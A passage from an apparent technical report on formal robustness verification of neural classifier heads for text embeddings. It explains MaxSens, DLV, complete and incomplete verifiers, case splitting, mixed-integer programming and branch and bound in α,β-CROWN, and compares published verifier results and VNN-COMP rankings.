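In the blog post's tests, MaxSens took a little over 0.0001 seconds to process one box for the smaller digit classifier. At that rate, a billion cells take about 30 hours for a single property, compared with safeNLP's limit of 20 seconds. The cells are independent, so many processors could share the work. Cutting each coordinate once therefore takes a lot of computation but is possible with 30 coordinates, though not with 384 on any hardware.

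One cut per coordinate may not be enough, because it only halves the error bound. If the bound has to fall to a tenth of its size, the grid may need ten parts per coordinate, which makes 10³⁰ cells for a compressed embedding.

A uniform grid also makes cuts that don't help, such as those along x₂ in the three-unit example. In their 2018 paper, Xiang and colleagues start with the whole box and bisect a cell only if its output range still overlaps the forbidden region. For a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers, this reduced the number of cells from 111,556 to 4,095 and the running time from 294 seconds to 21. The robotic arm needed 15 cells instead of 729.

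They also tried a digit classifier with 400 inputs, but allowed only nine pixels in one corner of the image to vary. Proving robustness for one image took 512 bisections, which equals 2⁹, the number of cells produced by halving the range of each of the nine pixels once. The experiment suggests that the method can handle a large network input if few coordinates vary, but an ε-cube around a sentence embedding lets every coordinate vary.

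Semantic boxes may be easier in this respect because they have narrow directions, and a grid with a fixed cell size only cuts coordinates that are wider than a cell. If five of the 30 coordinates need one cut each and the rest need none, the grid has 32 cells. Whether this grid is fine enough for a proof depends on how strongly the head responds to the uncut coordinates.

Later verifiers combine selective splitting with tighter bounds. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), for example, Wang, Pei and colleagues bisect the input and use formulas in the input variables to preserve some of the dependencies that plain intervals lose.

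### Runs with a coarse grid or none

Someone who applies MaxSens to sentence embeddings will therefore probably use a coarse grid, perhaps without noticing. The library's default cell size is 1.0, and an ε-cube with ε = 0.05 is only 0.1 wide in each coordinate, so the default setting does not split the cube. MaxSens then makes one pass through the network, which is as fast as a run with no grid.

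If such a run returns "holds", the proof is as valid as one from a fine grid. The output set contains all real outputs whatever the cell size, so coarse cells cannot make the method prove a false property. They do reduce the number of true properties it can prove, because a single pass succeeds only when the true margin exceeds the error from the intervals. A low number of proofs could equally mean that the classifier is fragile or that the bounds are loose.

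Interval error also affects comparisons between classifiers. Two heads may have the same true margins on the same boxes, yet one may pass far more often because its weights produce less interval error. Comparisons between boxes have a similar problem, because a smaller box reduces both the interval error and the region that the head must label correctly.

### "Violated" without a counterexample

Unlike most verifiers, MaxSens in NeuralVerification.jl can return "violated" without having found a counterexample. The library's version leaves out the initial test of the centres. It checks only whether each output box lies within Y, returning "holds" if they all do and "violated" as soon as one does not. Where the library returns "violated", the original algorithm would return "unsafe" in some cases and "uncertain" in the others.

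In the three-unit example without a grid, the calculated margin runs from below zero to above zero. The output box is therefore not contained in Y, and the library's check returns "violated" even though the property is true and no counterexample exists.

The documentation is easy to misread on this point because SISL says on the library's front page that "violated" means the network lacks the property. The page also warns users to interpret results with in mind that most of the algorithms are incomplete. When MaxSens returns "violated", it also returns the set of outputs it calculated, which extends beyond the allowed set, but it does not return an input that produces a forbidden output.

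Liu and colleagues state in their survey that a solver may return "violated" for a property that holds, and this happened in one of their own tests. The test used a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, with five inputs and six hidden layers. The property was that the network reports no conflict when another aircraft is far away. Other researchers had already proved this for wider ranges of inputs, but MaxSens returned "violated" after 0.44 seconds.

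Reluplex, a complete verifier, took 2,911 seconds to confirm a simpler version of the property that compares only two of the five outputs. ConvDual has tighter bounds and, although it is incomplete, proved the same version in less than a millisecond.

The survey also tested the tools on 150 robustness properties of digit classifiers. MaxSens and the other tools in its group that finished were fast, but they verified only a small share of the true properties. Counting their "violated" results as classifier errors would have made the networks look much less robust than they were.

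A "violated" result from MaxSens should therefore count as undecided unless someone finds a vector in the box that gets the wrong label. The quickest way to look for one is to run the head on the centre of each cell, as the original algorithm does, and perhaps on some corners and random points. If none of these is a counterexample, the next step is a finer grid or a verifier with tighter bounds.

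## How does DLV search a region for a change of label?

DLV (Deep Learning Verification) searches a region for a counterexample, whereas MaxSens calculates limits on a head's output and can prove a property without such a search. DLV moves through the region in steps, checks the label at each stop, and reports the region as safe if the label never changes. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) developed it for image classifiers in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, but expected the techniques to carry over to other settings. The search can produce a real counterexample, but a "safe" answer is harder to justify because a finite number of stops has to represent infinitely many vectors.

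### Steps and ladders

DLV starts from a region around an input in which a person would give every point the same label. Huang and colleagues call the network safe for that input and region if it gives every point in the region the same label as the input. For a box around a correctly labelled sentence, this is the robustness property from the earlier sections.

In DLV, a manipulation is a single step. DLV can set up the steps automatically from a step size s and a number of steps m. It picks some coordinates, lets each move up to m steps of size s in either direction, and holds the others fixed. Each manipulation moves at least one of the chosen coordinates up or down by s. With d chosen coordinates there are 3ᵈ − 1 manipulations, since each coordinate can go down, stay or go up, but they cannot all stay.

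A ladder is a sequence of such steps that starts at the input and ends when the next step would leave the region. Several next steps are possible from each stop, so the ladders together form a tree. If the label never changes along any ladder, the network is safe "with respect to manipulations", which covers only the stops.

The three-unit head from the section on MaxSens can serve as an example if its constant drops from 1.3 to 0.9. On the square where x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1, the margin is then

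0.9 − |x₁| + 0.2(x₂ + 1).

The property is now false, because the margin at the corner (1, −1) is −0.1. Suppose DLV starts at (0, 0) with s = 0.5 and m = 2, which gives 25 possible stops. One ladder goes from (0, 0) through (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −1). The margins along it are 1.1, 0.5 and −0.1, so the last stop is a counterexample.

### From one layer to the next

DLV can also take steps in the hidden layers. It does this because deeper layers are thought to separate the classes more cleanly, until a linear classifier can tell them apart. The main procedure, Algorithm 1, starts at a layer the user chooses and repeats three operations.

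1. **Choose a region for the layer.** In the starting layer, DLV picks the coordinates whose values lie furthest from the layer's average. In each later layer, the region has to be large enough that mapping it back one layer covers the previous region. DLV enlarges it until this is true.
2. **Choose the manipulations.** They must refine those of the previous layer. If a step there leads from one point to another, a sequence of steps in the new layer must connect the corresponding two points. The new search can therefore stop at places that the old one jumped over.
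3. **Search the ladders.** If the label changes, DLV reports a counterexample. Otherwise it reports that the network is safe for this region and these manipulations, and moves on to the next layer until it reaches the output.

The first two steps involve conditions such as "for every point in the old region, there is a sequence of steps in the new one". DLV passes these conditions to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution). DLV also uses Z3 to search within a layer.

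Exact refinement led to very small steps and an unacceptable amount of computation, so Huang and colleagues let the new sequence of steps pass within a set tolerance of its target. They prove that safety in one layer implies safety in the layer before it, but the proof assumes exact refinement.

A point in a hidden layer that gets the wrong label is a counterexample only if some input produces those hidden values. To check this, DLV works backwards through the network, using Z3 at each layer to search for values inside the region that lead to the point. If there are none, DLV discards the point.

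The three-unit head shows why mapping hidden points back to inputs matters. With the original constant of 1.3, interval arithmetic raised a false alarm at the hidden values (1, 1, 0). No input produces these values, so DLV drops them. With the constant at 0.9, the hidden values (1, 0, 0) give a margin of −0.1. They require x₁ = 1 and x₂ ≤ −1, and the only such point in the square is the corner (1, −1), which is therefore a real counterexample. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar step, approximating whole sets of inputs that lead to given outputs.

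If a search starts in a hidden layer and the user has specified no input region, DLV can't check whether an input lies within one. It can only confirm that some input produces the hidden values and gets a different label, and that input may be far from the original.

### Splitting the search into features

Even with m = 1, a full search over d coordinates has 3ᵈ stops, which is more than 10⁷¹ for 150 coordinates. DLV reduces this number by dividing the coordinates into small groups, called features, and assuming that the groups are independent. The image experiments used groups of five. Each group of five has 243 stops, so the 30 groups that make up 150 coordinates have 7,290 in total.

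Independence is a strong assumption. If x₁ and x₂ are treated as separate features in the example with constant 0.9, a step of size 1 from the centre in x₁ alone gives a margin of 0.1 in either direction, and a step of the same size in x₂ alone gives 0.9 or 1.3. The counterexample at (1, −1) appears only when both change.

DLV can combine changes by working through the features in sequence. A single-path search uses one fixed order, while a multi-path search tries many orders with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples branches of a tree at random and concentrates on promising ones. The multi-path search is guaranteed to converge only with infinite sampling, so a finite run may miss a counterexample.

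### When are finitely many stops enough?

Huang and colleagues prove that if a search finds no label change and meets two main conditions, the whole region is safe. The first condition is that the boxes spanned by the search's steps together cover the region, where each step's box has the step's start and end points at opposite corners.

The second is that every manipulation is minimal, so no smaller step leads to a point inside the manipulation's box whose label differs from the labels at both ends. If a minimal step has the same label at both ends, all the points in between must have that label too, so checking the ends is enough.

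Digital images can meet this condition because a pixel has only 256 levels, so no image lies between two that differ by one level in a single pixel. For real-valued coordinates, however, the condition is almost the same as the property itself on a smaller scale, because knowing that a step between two points with the same label is minimal requires knowing that the label never changes in the box between them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking minimality is generally intractable and that computing minimal manipulations is not practical.

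A head with one input shows what happens when the condition fails. Let the margin be

|x − 0.5| − 0.1

for x from −1 to 1, which two ReLU units can compute. Starting at 0 with a step of 1, the search stops at −1, 0 and 1, where the margins are 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4. But the margin is zero or less everywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The step from 0 to 1 was not minimal.

Halving the step finds the counterexample at 0.5. A step of one third misses it again, because the nearest points checked are 1/3 and 2/3. A finer grid can therefore miss a counterexample that a coarser one finds. Any step of 0.2 or less is certain to find a counterexample here, but a user would have to know the width of the bad interval to choose such a step.

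The paper on DLV gives an example of the same failure. The network has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, and it classifies points as above or below a curve. DLV searched a square with sides of length 2 around the point (3.59, 1.11), using nine stops in the input layer: the centre, the corners and the midpoints of the sides. All nine had the same label, although the square contained points of both classes. DLV then moved to the first hidden layer and selected two of its units. It found a change of label there, but only because one of the new stops happened to land where the label was different.

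Counterexamples can also lie at the edge of a region. In the earlier three-unit head with constant 0.9, the margin is at least 0.2 at all 16 points whose coordinates are ±0.25 or ±0.75, but it is −0.1 at the corner (1, −1). The 16 points are the centres of the cubes with which MaxSens proved the original property. The counterexamples fill two thin triangles in the lower corners, which make up 1.25% of the square. One hundred random tests would miss both triangles about 28% of the time.

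The boxes between these 16 points reach only as far as ±0.75, but the grid still meets the coverage condition if the formal definition is read literally, because the boxes of steps that lead out of the region also count. The step from (0.75, −0.75) to (1.25, −1.25) spans a box that contains the corner (1, −1). This step is also minimal, since its two ends have different labels. But the search does not check stops outside the region, so it misses the change. The proof therefore seems to need a grid that ends exactly on the boundary. DLV's automatically chosen regions have such a grid in the starting layer, which is why the 25-stop search found the corner.

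A limit on how quickly the margin can change would solve both problems. In the 16-point example, every point of the square lies within 0.25 of a grid point in each coordinate. Over that distance the margin can fall by at most 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.3. The lowest margin on the grid is 0.2, which is too small to prove the property. With the original constant of 1.3, the lowest grid margin is 0.6, so the same 16 evaluations are enough for a proof. MaxSens calculates a looser limit of this kind for every cell. DLV has no such limit and relies on the assumption of minimality instead.

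### Sound, complete or neither?

Published descriptions of DLV's guarantees appear to contradict each other. Huang and colleagues describe their method as sound, and as complete if the manipulations are minimal. Liu and colleagues' survey describes the original DLV as complete, and as sound if the search tree is minimal.

The disagreement is mostly about words, because both groups describe the same guarantee, which is that a "safe" answer from DLV is correct when the steps are minimal. Huang and colleagues call this completeness because they treat DLV as a search for counterexamples, and a complete search finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Liu and colleagues call it soundness because they treat DLV as a prover, and a sound prover reports that a property holds only if it does.

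DLV's other guarantee is that every counterexample it reports is real. This does not depend on minimality, because DLV maps the point back to an input and runs the network on it. Huang and colleagues do not define "sound", but they seem to mean this guarantee. Liu and colleagues include it in their definition of completeness, which requires that the solver never answer "unknown" and that every "violated" answer be correct. A tool that meets this definition can still wrongly report that a property holds.

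If completeness means settling every property correctly, as it has so far in this report, the original DLV is neither sound nor complete unless its steps are minimal. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), a later survey with the same first author, is more cautious than the DLV paper. It lists layer-by-layer refinement under methods that compute converging bounds, separately from those with deterministic guarantees.

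The version in NeuralVerification.jl, the Julia library that also contains MaxSens, is a different algorithm in important respects. Liu and colleagues describe it as sound but not complete. They also write that it builds its search tree heuristically and that the tree may not be minimal, which would seem to rule out soundness. The code resolves this:

1. It calculates a range for every unit by interval arithmetic. If the output range lies within the allowed set, it returns "holds".
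2. Otherwise it samples points in each layer, changing one unit at a time from a central point.
3. If a sampled point leads to a forbidden output, it looks for an input in the box that produces this point, using mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimisation problems with both continuous and whole-number variables. If it finds one, it returns "violated" together with that input.
4. If it gets through all layers without finding such an input, it returns "violated" together with the output range.

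The answer "holds" comes only from the interval bounds, so a poor search tree cannot make it wrong. The code therefore fits the description "sound but not complete".

The Julia version can therefore prove only what a single pass of interval arithmetic proves, while MaxSens with a grid can prove more. For the three-unit head with constant 1.3, where a single pass fails, the Julia DLV returns "violated" although the property is true.

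Its search can add real counterexamples, but it is narrower than the original. With the constant at 0.9, the hidden values at the centre of the square are (0, 0, 1). Changing one unit at a time never leads to (1, 0, 0), the hidden values at the corner counterexample. The tool could still find a counterexample in the output layer if it samples a margin between −0.1 and 0.

If a verifier answers "violated" and returns an input vector, that vector is a counterexample. If it returns only an output range, as MaxSens does, the property is still undecided.

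### The image experiments

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the four experiments below, the search started in a hidden layer and used a step of 1.0.

| Images | Network parameters | Coordinates DLV could change | Result | Time to find a label change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,810 | 150 of 21,632 | Label changed for most images within 100 coordinates | Up to several minutes |
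| Small colour photographs | 1,250,858 | 500 | Label changes found | Seconds to 20 minutes |
| German traffic signs | Not stated | 1,000 | A stop sign became a speed limit | Seconds to about 20 minutes |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 138,357,544 | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | One street sign changed label after 6,346 coordinates; no change found for another | Not stated |

DLV was applied to networks that were large for 2016. Reluplex, from the same period, was demonstrated on networks with 300 ReLU units. But DLV's results on the largest networks are counterexamples, which require only one successful path through the tree.

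The "safe" results are much weaker. When DLV could change at most 40 coordinates of a digit's first hidden layer, it reported safety at every layer of the network. With three values per coordinate, a full grid would have about 10¹⁹ points, far too many for a laptop to check. The result must therefore depend on the independence of the features as well as on minimality. It also applies to changes in hidden values, so it does not directly show how much the pixels may change.

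In a comparison on 500 images of digits, DLV followed a single path and found a label change for 52.3% of the images when it could change 75 coordinates, 79% with 150, and 98% with 450. It took one to two minutes per image. Two attack methods, which look for misclassified inputs without claiming to search exhaustively, succeeded on 97.2% and 99% of the images at their strongest settings. The images for which DLV found no label change are not verified, because a single path leaves most of the region unexplored. Huang and colleagues conclude that verification takes time exponential in the number of features and requires too much computation to be practical for larger images.

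### What would a step be in an embedding?

A pixel value has 256 levels, so its smallest step is one level, but an embedding coordinate has no such natural unit. Computers store the coordinate with finite precision, yet a standard 32-bit format has more than five million values between 0.04 and 0.06. Checking every combination is infeasible even for a few coordinates, so the user has to choose a larger step, and the data don't determine which size is correct.

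Suppose DLV searches an ε-cube with ε = 0.05 around a compressed embedding of 30 coordinates. A step of 0.05 gives each coordinate three values, so the search has 3³⁰ points to check, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. At a million evaluations per second, this would take six and a half years. A step of 0.01 gives 11³⁰ points, or about 10³¹. Neither search would prove the property, because the head could still change its label between points. Splitting each coordinate's range in two for MaxSens gives about a billion cells, and the property is proved for every point in each cell that passes.

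Grouping the coordinates into features would make the search feasible, but treating the groups as independent is hard to justify. Each of the 30 compressed coordinates mixes all 384 original ones, and a hidden unit of the head can combine any of the 30. A counterexample may well require several groups to change together.

A fixed step also suits semantic boxes poorly, because a step that works for a wide side may overshoot a narrow one immediately. The theory allows a different step size for each coordinate, but the DLV tool uses the same one for all the coordinates it selects. Rotating the axes also changes the points the search visits, so two teams could search the same region with the same step size and get different answers.

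For images, a manipulation can also represent a meaningful change, such as a scratch or different lighting. But moving one embedding coordinate by 0.01 usually matches no edit to the text. The natural steps for text are changes to letters and words, which move the embedding by different distances in different directions. Mapping back to the head's input doesn't produce a text edit either, because that input is a vector, not a sentence.

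It is better to base the step on the head itself. Suppose the absolute slopes of the margin in the 30 coordinates add up to at most 20 everywhere in the ε-cube. Moving from the centre to any other point then changes the margin by at most 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the margin at the centre is above 1, evaluating that one point proves the property for the whole cube.

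## What separates a complete verifier from an incomplete one?

The slope argument for an ε-cube proves a property when the margin at the centre is above 1. If the margin is 0.9, the property may still be true, but the argument cannot prove it. An incomplete verifier leaves the property undecided at that point, while a complete one divides the problem into smaller cases and continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Both kinds can be sound, in which case a result of "holds" is a proof. If a sound verifier finishes without a proof, the reader can conclude from this alone that the property is false only if the verifier is also complete.

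### What each answer means

The table below also includes searches that report success when they find no counterexample. One, SobolBox, entered VNN-COMP in 2025. It spreads test points evenly over the box, uses local optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. The tool's description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, calls this answer "high-confidence but unsound".

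| Answer | Sound, complete verifier | Sound, incomplete verifier | Unsound search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Holds" | Every vector in the box gets the label | Every vector in the box gets the label | The search found no counterexample; there may be one |
| "Violated", with a vector | The property is false | The property is false | The property is false |
| "Violated", without a vector | The property is false, but the user cannot check this directly | Undecided | Undecided |
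| "Unknown" | Does not occur | Undecided | Undecided |
| Timeout | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

An unsound search can still refute a property, because anyone can run the head on the vector it returns.

Time limits remove part of a complete verifier's advantage. In *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer allowed 500 seconds for each of the 1,080 safeNLP properties, 25 times the competition's limit. α,β-CROWN and their own tool, NeuralSAT, each proved 411 properties, refuted 648 and left 21 undecided. For those 21, the user learned no more from a complete verifier than from an incomplete one.

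Authors also define completeness differently. In the introduction to their survey, Liu and colleagues call an algorithm complete if it reports that a property holds whenever the property does hold. Their formal definition is stricter because it rules out "unknown" answers. A tool that proved every true property but answered "unknown" to every false one would meet the looser definition but not the formal one. Casadio and colleagues call a verifier complete if its possible answers are true and false, and incomplete if they are true and "unknown". The Julia version of MaxSens would look complete by that test, since it returns "violated" where it should return "unknown".

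Whether a verifier is complete can also depend on its settings. Casadio and colleagues use ERAN as an incomplete verifier but mention that it can combine its bounds with an exact solver.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU unit is on if its input z is positive and off otherwise. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the head is a linear function. Finding its lowest margin is then a linear program: minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve each one quickly, but there can be very many combinations of states.

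Bounds on z determine some units' states in advance. If z stays between 0.2 and 0.9 throughout the box, the unit is always on. A unit is undecided only if its z can be either positive or negative, and each undecided unit doubles the number of cases. Ten undecided units give 1,024 cases, and 40 give about 10¹².

If all 128 hidden units of a safeNLP head were undecided, there would be 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations. Most of them could never occur, because 128 units divide a 30-dimensional space into at most about 2 × 10²⁹ linear pieces, but that is still far too many to check one at a time.

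No verifier is likely to avoid this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. This can be shown with 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A formula consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. VNN-COMP's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, encodes such formulas as networks with one hidden layer. A similar construction works as follows:

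1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. The clause "a or not b or c" becomes the unit ReLU(b − a − c). For inputs of 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if the clause is satisfied.
3. For each variable x, the network adds ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
4. The margin is the sum of all these terms.

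The margin is never negative, and it is zero only where the inputs are all 0 or 1 and satisfy every clause. It is therefore positive throughout the box exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that could settle every such property quickly could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer.

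If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists expect, every complete verifier needs more than polynomial time on some networks, but ordinary networks may be much easier. An older VNN-COMP benchmark has 186 properties of aircraft networks that each have five inputs and 300 hidden units. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In tests by Duong and colleagues, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN settled all 186 within the 500-second limit.

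### Case splitting in Reluplex and Marabou

The most direct exact method is to consider the two states of an undecided unit separately. In the three-unit head from the section on MaxSens, the margin is

1.3 − h₁ − h₂ + 0.2h₃, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁) and h₃ = ReLU(x₂ + 1).

Splitting h₁ into its two states cuts the square at x₁ = 0, the same cut that worked for interval arithmetic. Solving a linear program for each half then proves the property.

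Reluplex delays such splits as long as possible. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to find values that satisfy all the linear conditions for a counterexample. It then checks whether each output equals the ReLU of its input. In the three-unit head, the simplex method might return h₁ = h₂ = 1 at x₁ = 1. Since h₂ should be 0 there, Reluplex corrects the value and searches again. It splits a unit into its two states only after correcting it repeatedly.

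Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Before the search begins, it calculates bounds for all units, which settles some of their states. Casadio and colleagues report that it now also includes mixed-integer programming and over-approximation methods.

NeuralSAT adds a technique from programs that solve logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of unit states cannot lead to a counterexample, it records the combination and skips every other branch that contains it. It also tries to show that units are always on or always off, because each unit settled halves the number of remaining combinations.

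### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent an undecided ReLU exactly by using a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If z lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, the conditions on the output h are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. A solver then minimises the margin over the whole box. A positive minimum proves the property. Otherwise, the input that gives the minimum is a counterexample.

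Solvers usually start by letting a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The possible pairs (z, h) then fill a triangle bounded by h = 0, h = z and the line

h = u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle contains the real ReLU values but also impossible ones, so the result is only a lower bound on the margin. If this bound is too low for a proof, the solver splits the problem by fixing some of the a variables at 0 or 1, then solves again. Tighter values of l and u shrink the triangle, so good initial bounds can save a lot of splitting.

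This method suits text heads because they are small. Duong and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's recent improvement on safeNLP to a mixed-integer step that runs before its main search. NeuralSAT settled 1,059 properties, up from 1,018, and proved 33 more than before.

### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

Solving a linear program for every case is slow for large networks. α,β-CROWN replaces most of this work with bounds that a graphics processor can calculate for many cases at once. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two lines. The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line is αz, with a slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines into the formula for the margin gives a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true margin. Its minimum over the box is at a corner that is easy to identify.

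In the three-unit head, the upper lines give h₁ ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x₁)/2. Adding them gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, so the margin is at least 0.3. This proves the property without splitting, which interval arithmetic could not do.

Straight lines are not always enough. Consider a head with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 0.5).

The lowest margin is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the property is true. The best linear lower bound, with α = 0.25 for the second unit, is −0.15. Branch and bound handles this as follows:

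1. **Bound.** Calculate a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this case is proved.
2. **Test.** Look for an input with a margin of zero or less. If there is one, the property is false and the search ends.
3. **Branch.** Otherwise, choose an undecided unit, create one case with it on and another with it off, and repeat the process for both.

Splitting on the first unit gives the cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. For x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are 0 and the margin is 0.6. For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x exactly. With α = 0.5 for the second, the lower bound becomes

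0.6 − x + 2 × 0.5 × (x − 0.5) = 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, so the property is proved.

The letters in the tool's name refer to two improvements to these bounds. The α part adjusts the slopes to raise the lower bound, as in the example. The β part accounts for the splits. If a case requires z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the linear lower bound, with β ≥ 0, gives another valid lower bound for that case. The subtraction lowers the bound where z is positive but raises it where z is negative, which is the part of the box that the case excludes. A good choice of β can therefore raise the bound's lowest value over the whole box.

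### When does splitting make a method complete?

Splitting on ReLU units always ends, because k undecided units give at most 2ᵏ cases. In each final case the head is linear, so a linear program finds the exact lowest margin. Any sound bounding method therefore becomes complete if it can split every undecided unit and solves the final cases exactly. Casadio and colleagues similarly write that branch and bound is neither complete nor incomplete in itself.

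Splitting may not help without an exact calculation at the end. In the earlier example, two hidden units both equal x₁ + 2 and are always on, so there is nothing to split. Interval arithmetic still gives a lowest margin of −1.9, while a linear program finds the correct value, 0.1.

With a smooth activation function such as tanh, splitting a unit's input range makes the graph straighter within each part but never exactly straight, so the bounds can become as tight as the user likes without reaching the true value. PyRAT's developers accordingly describe it as complete for ReLU networks, though it also supports other kinds of network.

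Splitting the input box finely enough can prove any true property, as shown in the section on MaxSens. It can also refute a property if the margin is negative somewhere, provided the tool tests a point in each cell. But if the lowest margin is exactly zero and occurs at a single point, the search may never end, because the cell containing that point never gets a positive lower bound and the tests may never hit the point itself. For a ReLU head, splitting on units avoids this problem because the final linear program finds the minimum directly.

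### ERAN and Marabou on the same boxes

Casadio and colleagues ran ERAN and Marabou on the same heads and the same sets of boxes. Each set for robot questions had 3,400 boxes, and each set for medical queries had 989. ERAN, as they used it, draws linear bounds around the ReLUs and does not search through their states, whereas Marabou is complete. The table gives the share of boxes each tool proved for heads with ordinary training.

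| Boxes | ERAN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, ε-cubes with ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% |
| Robot, character-level variants | 0.87% | 4.88% |
| Robot, word-level variants | 1.80% | 11.69% |
| Medical, ε-cubes with ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% |
| Medical, character-level variants | 39.71% | 64.03% |
| Medical, repeated letters only | 48.71% | 66.83% |
| Medical, Polyjuice rewrites | 50.09% | 61.57% |

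In their summary, Casadio and colleagues compare Marabou's highest rate, 66.83%, with ERAN's highest, 50.09%, but these figures come from different boxes. Marabou leads by 18 percentage points on the boxes built from repeated letters, 11 on the Polyjuice boxes, and 33 on the medical ε-cubes.

The choice of verifier also affects which boxes look best. With ERAN, the Polyjuice boxes have the highest verification rate in the medical data, ten times that of the ε-cubes. With Marabou, they have the lowest rate of any medical semantic boxes, 1.6 times that of the ε-cubes. Much of the ε-cubes' apparent weakness therefore came from ERAN's bounds.

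The choice of verifier can reverse a comparison between heads. Casadio and colleagues trained another head for robot questions on data that included character-level variants. On all seven kinds of semantic box, ERAN's verification rate was lower for this head than for the ordinary one, while Marabou's was higher. On the character-level boxes, ERAN's rate fell from 0.87% to zero and Marabou's rose from 4.88% to 8.49%. Marabou's results for this head contradict Casadio and colleagues' conclusion that adding variants to the training data reduces verifiability. The new head probably kept its label on more boxes but was harder for ERAN to bound.

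They attribute Marabou's advantage to the greater precision of Reluplex, which plausibly explains its lead over ERAN. If both tools are sound, the property holds on every box that Marabou verified and ERAN did not, and ERAN most likely failed there because its bounds were too loose. However, the published rates come without time limits or timeout counts, so it is unclear how many of either tool's failures were timeouts.

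Casadio and colleagues also write that Marabou's precision lets it prove more than α,β-CROWN, but their final experiment contradicts this. That experiment used the medical Polyjuice boxes and a head trained to resist the worst points in them.

| Verifier | Boxes proved |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 88.41% |
| Marabou | 82.24% |
| ERAN | 57.36% |
| CORA | 29.10% |

If Marabou had finished on every box, no sound verifier could have proved more. The gap of 6 percentage points, or about 61 boxes, must therefore consist of true properties that Marabou failed to settle, presumably because it ran out of time. The two complete verifiers differed in speed, not precision. Marabou's rates in the earlier comparison may also understate how many of the properties are true.

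The two incomplete tools differ by 28 points on the same boxes, which is more than the difference between ERAN and Marabou. We therefore can't infer much about how many proofs a tool will miss just from knowing that it is incomplete.

### Which tools lead?

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025. The 2025 ranking covers 16 benchmarks, and the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points.

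| Place in 2025 | Tool | Score | Answers credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 |

nnenum settled more properties than NNV but scored lower because every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size. SobolBox's total includes 1,122 "holds" answers, none of which is a proof. Marabou came fourth in 2024 and is not in the 2025 ranking. The order may have changed in the 2026 edition, whose results were due in Lisbon in July according to Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

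A verifier that ranks high overall may not give the best result on a particular classifier head. α,β-CROWN's team adjusts its settings for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT uses the same settings for all of them. When Duong and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with its default settings, it settled only 61% of the aircraft properties, compared with 100% after tuning. The difference was small on safeNLP, where it settled 1,047 properties with default settings and 1,059 after tuning.

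DLV (2016) and MaxSens (2017) predate these tools, and neither is in the 2025 ranking. Liu and colleagues class MaxSens as a reachability method, which calculates the possible outputs, and DLV as a combination of reachability and search. Current verifiers use both ideas in stronger forms. NeuralSAT and NNV search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, as DLV might, but they do not treat a failed search as evidence that the property holds. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on proofs that use linear bounds with branch and bound. Linear bounds lose less information than MaxSens's intervals, and branch and bound splits the problem only where necessary for the proof.

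## Can a verifier's answer be wrong?

Soundness is a property of an algorithm, but researchers run a program that implements it. A reported proof can fail in three ways:

- The program has a bug and does not carry out the algorithm correctly.
- The verifier rounds its own calculations and reports a bound that is better than the true one.
- The proof is correct for the network as a formula over real numbers, but the program that classifies texts also rounds, and its label differs from the formula's.

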